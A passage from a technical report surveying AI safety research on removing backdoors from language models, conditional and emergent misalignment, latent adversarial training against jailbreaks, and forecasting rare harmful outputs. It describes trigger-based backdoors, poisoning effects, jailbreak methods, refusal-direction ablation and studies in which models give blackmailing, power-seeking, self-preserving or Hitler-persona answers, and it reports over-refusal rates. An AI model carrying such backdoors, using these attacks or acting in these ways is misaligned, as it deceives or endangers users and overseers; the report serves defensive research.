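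Training away the second backdoor then removed most of what was left. When this training taught the agent to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When it taught the agent to name the known trigger and refuse, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The difference is small, but it is consistent with the evidence in *Sleeper Agents* that teaching a model to recognize triggers may not be the best way to make it ignore them.

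Rough knowledge of the trigger seems to help, as rough group definitions did on CelebA. When both triggers were the same general type, such as two place names, installing the second backdoor always at least weakened the original attack. Multiple backdoors in one model were harder to erase, and only 36% were gone after the first step. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers of a cleaned agent that behaved normally. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs those internal activations directly, is another way to target a backdoor without its trigger.

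Safety training can also spread a backdoor. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and learns from a teacher model's assessment of them. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) found that a backdoored teacher could make its student safer on ordinary inputs while passing on the backdoor.

### Misconduct that returns with a cue

Some triggers form without anyone choosing them. Fine-tuning a model on narrow misconduct, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can cause emergent misalignment, in which the model misbehaves broadly, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three common remedies: mixing benign data into the training set, training on benign data afterward, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction, only during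 training, that requests or excuses the bad behavior, so that the model has less reason to adopt it generally.

All three remedies appeared to work on ordinary questions. The researchers then added cues from the training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. For inoculated models, it was the inoculation prompt.

| Remedy and measure | No remedy, no cue | Remedy, no cue | Remedy, with cue |
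|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing 20% insecure code with 80% benign chats: misaligned answers | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 10,000 benign chats after insecure code: misaligned answers | 20% | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Inoculation against a Hitler persona: model says it is Hitler | 31% | Near 0% in most runs | Nearly 100% |
| The same inoculation: misaligned answers | 11% | 6% | 13% |

The first two rows are for GPT-4o and the last two for GPT-4.1. The 20% baseline comes from an earlier study of insecure code, in which 65% of answers to code-like prompts were misaligned. So mixing probably reduced the cued misconduct too, but far less than the ordinary test suggests. In the persona experiment, every prompt used a distinctive answer format from the training data, and the cue was added to that format.

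Mixing left the largest gap for insecure code. GPT-4o still looked safe on ordinary questions when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. An average over realistic traffic would also hide the problem. If one prompt in a thousand contained the cue, a 22.3% failure rate on those prompts would add only about 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate. The cue can also be a topic rather than a format. After training on a mixture where only the fish recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

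Later benign training did much better. A rate of 0.41% is about ten answers in 2,400, and most of the misconduct came from two of the eight questions. However, that experiment used fairly plentiful benign data and brief harmful training. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a 2025 reinforcement learning study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which safety training on chats eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests with agents. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar gap in Claude's safety data, which was nearly all chats without tools.

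Inoculation produced the least predictable triggers. Some models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" also took on the Hitler persona after "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even after "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With the "be funny" prompt, the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across training runs. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only after prompts very close to it.

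Anthropic uses inoculation in production training, where MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. That training may be safer than these experiments because the model learns from its own answers and those answers include written reasoning. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's, misalignment under the exact inoculation prompt was 11.6% instead of 21.6%. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers that included written reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

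### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Benign training data can increase misconduct under a trigger as well as hide it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples in which the assistant gamed the stated grading criterion under an inoculation prompt. The model then gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time, up from 4.3% before training. When the researchers replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own honest answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary one.

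The explanation is a version of the Waterbirds problem. The task and the trigger always occur together in the harmful examples, so those examples alone can't show which one the bad behavior depends on. Clean examples of the same task show that it depends on the trigger. Pictures of waterbirds on land similarly show that the label doesn't depend on the background, but that leaves the bird itself, which is the feature the developer wants the model to use.

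Clarke and colleagues express this with a simple regression model. It predicts the fraction of a trait that appears on ordinary prompts containing the trigger:

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and $q$ runs from 0 to 1 as the clean tasks become more like the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly regularization resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The trigger is a small part of each prompt, so $c$ is much larger than $a$. With $a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$ and $n_p = 5{,}000$, the formula gives 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. In an experiment of that size with a harmless trait, answering users named Michael in German, the rate rose from 0% to 72%.

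In the formula, unrelated clean data makes $q$ zero and has no effect. In the misalignment experiment, math problems did not raise the rate, but a general set of instructions raised it to 9.7%. The regression model also does not explain why some models learn a backdoor from poisoned data alone once there is enough of it. The language-model experiments used two small models, so the size of the effect in a large training run is unknown.

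A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on it separately can therefore be falsely reassured. The advice from image benchmarks to collect more varied data is also harder to apply, because examples that closely resemble the harmful ones but lack their trigger can make the harmful behavior depend more on the trigger.

### Whether planted behavior is good evidence

Researchers call models with deliberately produced flaws "model organisms", after the mice that biologists infect to test treatments. Hubinger defends the comparison but accepts its limits. *Sleeper Agents* examined what would happen if a model were already deceptive, and provides little evidence about how likely that is. But editing the models' written reasoning changed what they did, so the deceptive reasoning affected their behavior. Hubinger also told Filan that critics can't easily predict whether deception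 that arose naturally would be easier or harder to remove, and that an imperfect experiment is better evidence than theory alone.

The main objection is that fine-tuning may store a planted behavior differently from one that develops over long training. Hubinger concedes that this matters especially for methods that inspect a model's internals. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested such methods on 61 models with planted behaviors and 96 further variants. The way researchers had planted a behavior strongly affected how easily the methods detected it, and more realistic training often made detection harder. Planting can also damage a model. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that none of the models it examined performed close to its original version across a full set of tests, and that several repeated their training text in unrelated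 tasks.

A planted backdoor doesn't have to be realistic if its purpose is to provide a worst case. *Three types of model organism* puts sleeper agents in this category because if safety training removes a backdoor that is harder to remove than any natural one, developers can be more confident that it will work in practice. The Llama replication weakens this argument. Training a model to talk like a pirate suppressed most of its backdoors, so a safety method that succeeds on such a model may have removed only a fragile backdoor. Failures are more informative than successes here. The 100% rate after adversarial training shows that penalizing the failures a search finds can leave the target behavior intact, even if natural misconduct usually responds better.

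Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that models also acquire triggers by accident. In *Chunky Post-Training*, they searched production models for ordinary behaviors that appear in the wrong context. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5+8=13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher". Most of these failures persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts. They traced several failures in Tülu 3, whose training data is public, to accidental correlations in that data.

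These quirks and mistaken refusals are evidence that a model's behavior can depend on an arbitrary cue, which might seem the most artificial part of the backdoor experiments. They are not evidence of deceptive goals. *Conditional misalignment* falls between these cases and the backdoor experiments, because the researchers supplied the bad behavior but did not design most of its triggers.

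## Latent adversarial training

A trigger, whether planted or accidental, can change a model's output only by changing its activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. In latent adversarial training (LAT), a developer therefore disturbs the activations directly until a harmful behavior appears, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. This avoids having to search for the input that triggers the behavior.

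### From unknown inputs to known layers

Suppose a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains the prime factors of a certain 617-digit number. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but nobody knows how to find them, so adversarial training can't include such a prompt. Some of the model's activations must differ when the factors are correct, though, or it couldn't respond to them. A search that edits activations could trigger the same behavior without the factors.

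Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a form of relaxed adversarial training, in which the search has to show that the model could misbehave but doesn't have to find a real input that makes it do so. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) credits the idea to earlier posts by Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn. Other researchers had already used LAT on image classifiers, mostly to make them robust to small pixel changes. Casper and colleagues tested whether it also protects against failures the developer has not foreseen.

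They divide the model into two parts. The first, $f_\theta$, turns an input into activations at some layer, and the second, $g_\theta$, turns those activations into an output. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the disturbance, $\varepsilon$ limits its size, and $y_i$ is the correct output. The formula differs from ordinary adversarial training only in where the disturbance enters. The limit is necessary because a large enough change near the last layer could force the model to write any word, however much it was trained.

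Casper and colleagues disturb a model's activations to simulate what an unforeseen input might do to them. They do not expect real attackers to edit activations. Similarly, Vulnerability-Aware Alignment displaces a model's parameters to simulate a customer's later fine-tuning.

The researchers first trained eight backdoors into each model, then trained it on clean data with either LAT or ordinary adversarial training. For the language models, they used embedding-space adversarial training as the ordinary version, which perturbs the numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. They compared each method's tradeoff between accuracy on normal data and robustness.

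LAT did best on images, where its improvement in this tradeoff was 68% larger than adversarial training's, both for 18 kinds of attack not used in training and for backdoors triggered by an image patch. For backdoors triggered by a natural feature of the image, its improvement was only 1.5% larger. On Redwood's injury dataset, it was about 1% larger for both human-written attacks and backdoors.

Results for a text-generating model were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted the same eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat in two experiments with different training data. LAT removed the backdoors better than embedding-space training in one experiment and worse in the other. Under some settings, each method made a backdoor stronger.

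### One training step

The search in these experiments was untargeted, meaning that it looked for any disturbance that raised the loss. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made it targeted. For each harmful request $x_i$ they had a refusal $y_i$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y_i$, and searched for the disturbance that made the harmful answer most likely:

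$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

Each training step runs the model on a harmful request and searches for a disturbance to its activations that makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. The search adds the disturbance at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate size limit at each, and changes only the activations for the request, not those for the answer. It computes which direction would have the intended effect, moves the disturbance a little that way, and shrinks it back to the limit if it has grown too large. After several repetitions, training updates the model's parameters to make the refusal likely and the harmful answer less likely even with the disturbance in place.

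A model could satisfy this objective by refusing everything. For Llama-3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows as the model's predictions on ordinary chats differ more from the original model's. For Llama-2-7B, they alternated LAT with ordinary fine-tuning on these chats, but this approach generally worked less well.

An untargeted search can succeed by making the model write nonsense, which also has a high loss, whereas a targeted search concentrates on the harmful answer. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two directly and found that untargeted LAT matched targeted LAT against some attacks and did much worse against others.

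### The 2024 results on jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues compared LAT with refusal training, which uses the same requests and answers but no disturbance. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three training runs, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all in percent.

| | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
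| Direct requests | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

LAT lowered the success rate of PAIR, an automated attack, from 14.3% to 3.3%. But refusal training had made the model more vulnerable to PAIR than it was originally, so the improvement over the original model was only 5.6 points. MMLU accuracy fell by 2.6 points. The run in the last column perturbed both the embeddings and the later layers, and no Llama-3 run perturbed only one of them, so we can't tell how much the later layers contributed.

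The attack success rates may be overestimates. When the researchers read the answers themselves, they estimated that in some cases most of the attacks the automated grader had marked as successful were false positives. They also jailbroke the finished Llama-3 model by hand, although they describe this as relatively difficult.

LAT's saving in computation is easier to establish. R2D2, an adversarial training method that uses GCG to search for attacks in text, needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model as refusal training. LAT needed nine times as many as refusal training, or about 1/729 of R2D2's total, and used about 1/36 as many GPU-hours as R2D2. On Llama-2-7B, LAT did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure.

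LAT still takes much more computation than ordinary fine-tuning. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that an eight-step search accounts for about two-thirds of LAT's computation. They ran the search on a smaller copy of the model, with a quarter of the neurons in certain layers removed, and trained only a tiny set of added parameters. This saved 29.6% of the computation with a loss of robustness they call moderate, though they tested it only on classifiers.

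LAT also made suppressed knowledge harder to restore, but not very hard. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to forget hazardous biology and hacking knowledge, then retrained it on two of the forgotten examples for up to 20 steps. On average, this recovered 74.7% of the lost test performance without LAT and 59.9% with it. Much of the knowledge must therefore have remained in both models.

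### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

Sheshadri and colleagues next tried to remove backdoors from five language models that gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a keyword. They trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO) to prefer harmless answers, with and without LAT. In half the experiments, they also added approximate triggers, which a red team had reconstructed by studying the models.

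For four of the backdoors, the table shows the average safety score that a separate model gave the answers. Higher scores mean safer answers. The trigger was present in every test except those in the last column.

| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, approximate triggers | DPO with LAT, approximate triggers | DPO with LAT, tested without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
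| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

DPO alone left much of the harmful behavior in place and strengthened the fifth backdoor. LAT raised the scores far more, even without any information about the trigger. Adding the approximate triggers raised them by only another 0.5 to 1.1 points. LAT lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one point compared with DPO alone.

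The triggers still had some effect. With "ILoveAppleJuice" in the prompt, the model trained without approximate triggers scored 0.0, compared with 3.9 when the trigger was absent. An average score also can't show whether all the answers became somewhat safer or most became safe while a few stayed harmful.

These are nevertheless the best results in this report for a group with no training examples. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem in "Sleeper Agents", where a backdoor survived adversarial training, but they did not test it on the models from that paper. All of their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and in "Sleeper Agents" it was the largest models that kept their backdoors. The developers also knew roughly what they were looking for. The hidden behavior was a willingness to give harmful answers, and LAT used a separate collection of harmful answers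 for training.

### Rehearsing more kinds of harm

Robustness to one type of attack often doesn't transfer to another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examines models that rank documents or score chatbot responses. Stronger training against word swaps consistently made these models more robust to swaps. But neither that training nor gradient-based training reliably helped when an attacker inserted new content, and sometimes the stronger training made the models more vulnerable.

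Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that LAT has the same weakness. If every search aims at a fixed harmful answer, training repeatedly teaches the model to resist direct compliance, but real jailbreaks also draw out harmful role-play, computer code and answers in other languages. Some LAT methods remove a single "refusal direction", the typical difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, instead of using a target answer. Chen and colleagues expect this to produce mostly direct compliance too.

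Their method searches for 64 different disturbances at once, without specifying a harmful answer. It adds a disturbance $v_k$ to the activations at layer 10 and measures how the activations at layer 20 change. The average change over a batch of $N$ harmful requests is

$$c_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h_{20}(x_i;\,v_k)-h_{20}(x_i)\big]$$

where $h_{20}(x_i)$ is the model's activations at layer 20 and $h_{20}(x_i;v_k)$ is the same with the disturbance in place. The search then maximizes the nuclear norm of the matrix whose columns are $c_1,\dots,c_{64}$:

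$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_{64}}\ \big\lVert[c_1,\dots,c_{64}]\big\rVert_*$$

The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how far its columns extend in each independent direction. Suppose there are only two disturbances, and each causes a change of length 3 at layer 20. If both changes point the same way, the nuclear norm is $\sqrt{3^2+3^2}$, or about 4.2. If they are perpendicular, it is 3 + 3 = 6. Maximizing the norm therefore favors disturbances whose effects are large and point in different directions. Because $c_k$ is an average, each disturbance must also affect different requests in a similar way, or the changes will cancel.

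Training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under every disturbance, while a penalty keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. In one run of the search, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% under random disturbances to 67% nine steps later. The final disturbances produced recognizably different behaviors, including role-play and writing code.

Chen and colleagues compared this with four other LAT methods on seven attacks. Each cell in the table gives the mean harmfulness score across the attacks, calculated from the scores they published, followed by the over-refusal rate in percent. Lower is better for both.

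| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.4 / 5.6 | 15.7 / 10.0 | 50.8 / 1.2 |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 / 21.5 | 6.6 / 38.4 | 12.7 / 4.7 |
| ReFAT | 8.9 / 16.7 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 12.1 / 3.6 |
| Deep-Refusal | 9.0 / 18.1 | 6.7 / 32.3 | 11.9 / 3.9 |
| DAT | 8.7 / 15.4 | 6.3 / 27.4 | 10.9 / 3.3 |
| Target-free LAT | 4.1 / 12.5 | 4.2 / 19.5 | 5.3 / 4.2 |

Target-free LAT had the lowest average harmfulness on all three models. Much of its lead came from CodeChameleon, an attack that uses computer code. Target-free LAT lowered Qwen's score on this attack from 23.3 to 6.3, while the other four methods lowered it only to between 18.9 and 20.2. This fits the argument that earlier methods trained models against too few kinds of harm. Without CodeChameleon, target-free LAT had only a small advantage over DAT on Llama-3, with an average of 3.5 compared with 4.2,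 but its averages on Qwen and Mistral were still about half of DAT's.

Every LAT method increased over-refusal. Target-free LAT roughly doubled it on Qwen and Llama-3 and more than tripled it on Mistral, where three of the other four methods over-refused slightly less. The harmless but suspicious-looking requests in this test came from OR-Bench, which also supplied some of the training requests, so the real increase may be larger.

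Another experiment on Qwen varied the number of disturbances. Training with one targeted disturbance worked better than fine-tuning without any, and training with the 64 most dissimilar disturbances worked better still. Using all 512 gave no further improvement. Chen and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than number, but going from one disturbance to 64 increased both. A run with 64 similar disturbances would separate the two explanations.

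### Training on personality traits

Another way to avoid specifying the harm is to leave it out of the training data. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 66 short statements about character. The models learned to agree with 45 of them, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with the other 21, which described traits such as malice. The search perturbed the activations to reverse these responses, and training corrected the model, as in other forms of LAT.

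By comparison, they list 150,000 benign and 4,500 harmful examples for Sheshadri and colleagues' version of LAT. Training on traits took 5 to 10 minutes, compared with 45 to 90 minutes for LAT.

On Llama-3-8B, trait training and LAT gave similar protection. GCG's success rate fell from 27% to zero with both, while PAIR's fell from 25% to 3% with trait training and 2% with LAT. Across six collections of harmful requests, the trait-trained model failed on 2.6% of requests, compared with 6.9% for the original model. Le and colleagues did not report that comparison for LAT.

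The content of the statements seems to matter. An attack called TAP succeeded 26% of the time against the original model. Training on the intended answers lowered that rate to 6%, but training on reversed answers, which taught the model to agree with the bad traits, raised it to 38%. This somewhat resembles Anthropic's finding that training on advice about ethical dilemmas reduced blackmail, since in both cases the training data didn't show the behavior under test.

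But trait training worked poorly on Llama-2-7B. GCG attacks still succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 40% on the original model and 0% with LAT. Tuning for greater robustness lowered this to 16%, but the model answered fewer harmless requests. So the 66 statements can't be a general substitute for examples of harm.

### Independent tests of LAT

Le and colleagues also found that LAT damaged useful abilities much more than its developers had reported. It lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on grade-school math from 75.4% to 45.8%, while trait training lowered it to 73.7%. The original study's MMLU scores could not have shown this loss because MMLU mainly tests knowledge.

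The disagreement about Llama-2-7B is larger. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their LAT model complied with 96% of harmless requests. When Le and colleagues applied LAT to the same base model, the trained model complied with only 13% of their harmless requests, compared with 78% for the original. The two teams used different requests, which may explain part of the gap. If a model refuses nearly everything, its low attack success rate is weak evidence that it can recognize harm.

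The Llama-3 model trained with LAT refused 99.6% of harmless requests written to look harmful, and the model given trait training refused 97.3%. Le and colleagues count the difference in favor of their method, but neither model would be useful to someone with such a request. They do not give the original model's refusal rate, so we can't tell how much of the refusal came from the new training.

Embedding-space training did less damage than LAT but protected less well. On Llama-3-8B, it lowered math accuracy to 67.7% and nearly eliminated GCG's successes. PAIR still succeeded 26% of the time, about as often as against the original model. On Llama-2-7B, PAIR's success rate rose from 15% to 37%. Perturbations to the embeddings seem to capture less of PAIR's effect on the network than perturbations to later layers.

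Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) report more favorable results for LAT in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. They compared it with their own method, which adjusts selected activation features while the model is in use, without retraining it. On Llama-3.1-8B, LAT was about as safe as their method but reduced the model's usefulness considerably more. On the other three models, LAT was safer than their method at any setting. The comparison isn't exact, because LAT used about twice as much training data.

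Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, looked for weaknesses inside a LAT model. They calculated the refusal direction of Llama-2-7B-chat from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, then removed it from the activations at every layer. This attack requires access to the model's parameters. The table shows how often each version still refused 520 harmful requests after its own refusal direction was removed.

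| Version | Still refused | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original safety training | 20.4% | 16.9–23.9% |
| With LAT | 16.9% | 13.7–20.1% |
| With embedding-space training | 38.1% | 33.9–42.3% |

The difference between LAT and the original could be due to chance, but embedding-space training was clearly more robust. In the LAT model, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in how activations differed between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original, although Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to spread refusal across many directions. A refusal direction taken from the LAT model was also the most effective one to remove from the other two versions. Abbas and colleagues used the untargeted form of LAT at a single layer, so a targeted search at several layers might give a different result.

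### Whether a small disturbance covers an unforeseen input

The case for LAT rests on an assumption about distance. Suppose $x^*$ is a dangerous input that the developer has not thought of. For a disturbance at one layer, and an input with the same number of tokens as a training prompt $x_i$, LAT covers $x^*$ if

$$\lVert f_\theta(x^*)-f_\theta(x_i)\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

for at least one $x_i$ with a suitable correct answer. The unforeseen input then has the same effect as a disturbance that the search was allowed to try. If the model has a low loss for every allowed disturbance, it must also have a low loss on $x^*$. In DRO terms, the uncertainty set is a ball around each training prompt's activations.

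A jailbreak rarely meets these conditions exactly. It may add hundreds of tokens to a request, whereas the search changes the activations of a fixed number of tokens. LAT can still help if the extra text affects later activations in roughly the same way as some disturbance inside the ball. The lower success rates for attacks outside the training data suggest that this is often true, but they don't show which unseen inputs fall outside the ball.

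If the bound is too small, training can leave the misbehavior in place, as an example with a single activation shows. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever that activation exceeds 5. Ordinary prompts put it at 0 and a secret trigger puts it at 8. If the search can change the activation by at most 4, it finds nothing wrong. If the limit is 6, the search finds the misbehavior, but training could respond by merely raising the threshold from 5 to 7. The loss would then be low for every disturbance the search can reach, but the trigger would still work.

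A very large bound also causes problems. Casper and colleagues point out that many combinations of activations never occur for any real input, so the search can find failures that no prompt could cause. They partly limited this by keeping each disturbed activation within the range seen in the current batch. Training a model to refuse in impossible situations might also make it refuse in ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues found that increasing the strength of the disturbance from 5 to 15 on Qwen improved robustness, but increasing it further slightly reduced robustness and clearly increased over-refusal.

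There is no general rule for where to set the bound between these extremes. For a layer with 4,096 activations per token, a disturbance of length 6.4 could change one activation by 6.4 or all of them by 0.1, and these may have very different effects. Casper and colleagues say that the size is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. Chen and colleagues used a strength for Qwen that was ten times the one they used for Llama-3 and Mistral. Developers therefore choose the bound by testing against known attacks, so a method intended for unknown attacks is still tuned on known ones.

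The choice of layer also matters. In the factoring example, a disturbance after the model has checked the factors only needs to change the result of the check, but an earlier one would have to supply the correct factors, which is as hard as finding the trigger. Even disturbances at several layers may miss a behavior that depends on many activations at once. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding a fixed disturbance explores only straight-line directions around the activations, while real jailbreaks probably have more complicated effects.

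The target also limits coverage. A search that targets answers about weapons isn't directed at disturbances that make an agent falsify a safety report. Target-free LAT might also miss them, because it searches for disturbances only on harmful requests, which it then trains the model to refuse. In Anthropic's honeypots, the email that tempts a model to commit blackmail isn't a harmful request, and refusing to work would often be the wrong response. To use LAT there, a developer would need training scenarios in which the misconduct could occur and examples of what the model should do instead.

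## Measuring whether a rare failure has become rarer

After any of this training, the developer has to find out whether dangerous outputs have become rarer. Running the model on many prompts and counting the failures may not show this, because the count for a rare failure will often be zero both before and after training.

### What a clean run can rule out

If a model fails on a fraction $p$ of prompts, the chance that $n$ independent prompts produce no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

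$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A test of a million prompts with no failures therefore rules out failure rates above about three in a million. At that rate, ten billion prompts would still produce about 30,000 failures.

Showing that a rate has fallen is harder still. Suppose training lowers the failure rate from one in a million to one in ten million. On a million random prompts, the old model would produce no failures 37% of the time and the new one 90% of the time, so a run without failures is weak evidence that the training worked. To show with 95% confidence that the new rate is no higher than one in ten million, the developer would need about 30 million prompts without a failure. A model with exactly that rate would pass this test only 5% of the time.

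Worst-group accuracy doesn't have this problem, because the tester can draw examples from the group directly. If a classifier is right on 90% of 1,000 labeled pictures of waterbirds on land, the standard error is about one percentage point, however rare such pictures are in the world. A tester can do the same for a harm with a known form, such as direct requests for a weapon recipe. But nobody can sample prompts that defeat a model without first finding out which prompts do.

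Counting also wastes information. A prompt that yields a harmful answer once in a hundred tries is much closer to failure than one that does so once in a billion, but both will usually count as safe.

### Forecasting from near misses

In February 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed using these near misses to forecast failures that an evaluation is too small to contain. For each evaluation prompt they measure $p$, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior, and convert it to a score:

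$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and spreads out probabilities that would otherwise crowd near zero. Let $S(\psi)$ be the fraction of prompts that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, implies that for many distributions the highest scores follow a nearly straight line:

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the evaluation, then extend the line to rarer prompts. The table shows an invented example. Its first two rows come from an evaluation of 1,000 prompts, and the others are calculated from the line.

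| One prompt in | Score reached | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.6 | 0.00014% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −0.4 | 22% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.7 | 61% |

A developer who sampled one answer per prompt would probably have seen no failures in this evaluation. But the forecast implies that a deployment of 100,000 prompts is likely to include one that produces the failure more than half the time.

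To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two 2024 Claude models and their base models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

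The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer who made one forecast before training and one after could easily miss a tenfold improvement, or see one that did not happen. Using the same prompts both times might help, because some of the errors would cancel.

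The method also worked on milder misconduct. Jones and colleagues wrote system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. When no system prompt in the evaluation made the model favor the bad answer, the forecast of the highest probability of that answer was off by an average of 14 percentage points.

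In all of these tests, the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. The deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the evaluations. Going from a million test prompts to ten billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of ten thousand, ten times more than the largest factor tested.

### Estimating a rare output with a less safe model

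A forecast of this kind needs each prompt's probability of failure, which takes many samples to measure when it is small. Jones and colleagues mostly used a shortcut, the probability that the model writes one particular harmful sentence. This probability takes a single pass through the model to compute, but it excludes every other way the model could give the same information.

Angell and colleagues show how much checking a single answer can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The table compares 10,000 randomly sampled answers with the single answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next token.

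| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter more as the number of samples grows. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would produce a false alarm on 63% of requests even if every answer were a refusal. The figure for Olmo suggests that this judge made such mistakes much less often, at least on Olmo's refusals.

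To avoid sampling 10,000 answers for every request, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then correct for the difference between the two versions:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

The $k$ answers $y_i$ come from the unsafe version, which gives each one with probability $q(y_i\mid x)$. The original model would give the same answer with probability $p_\theta(y_i\mid x)$. The judge's verdict $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise.

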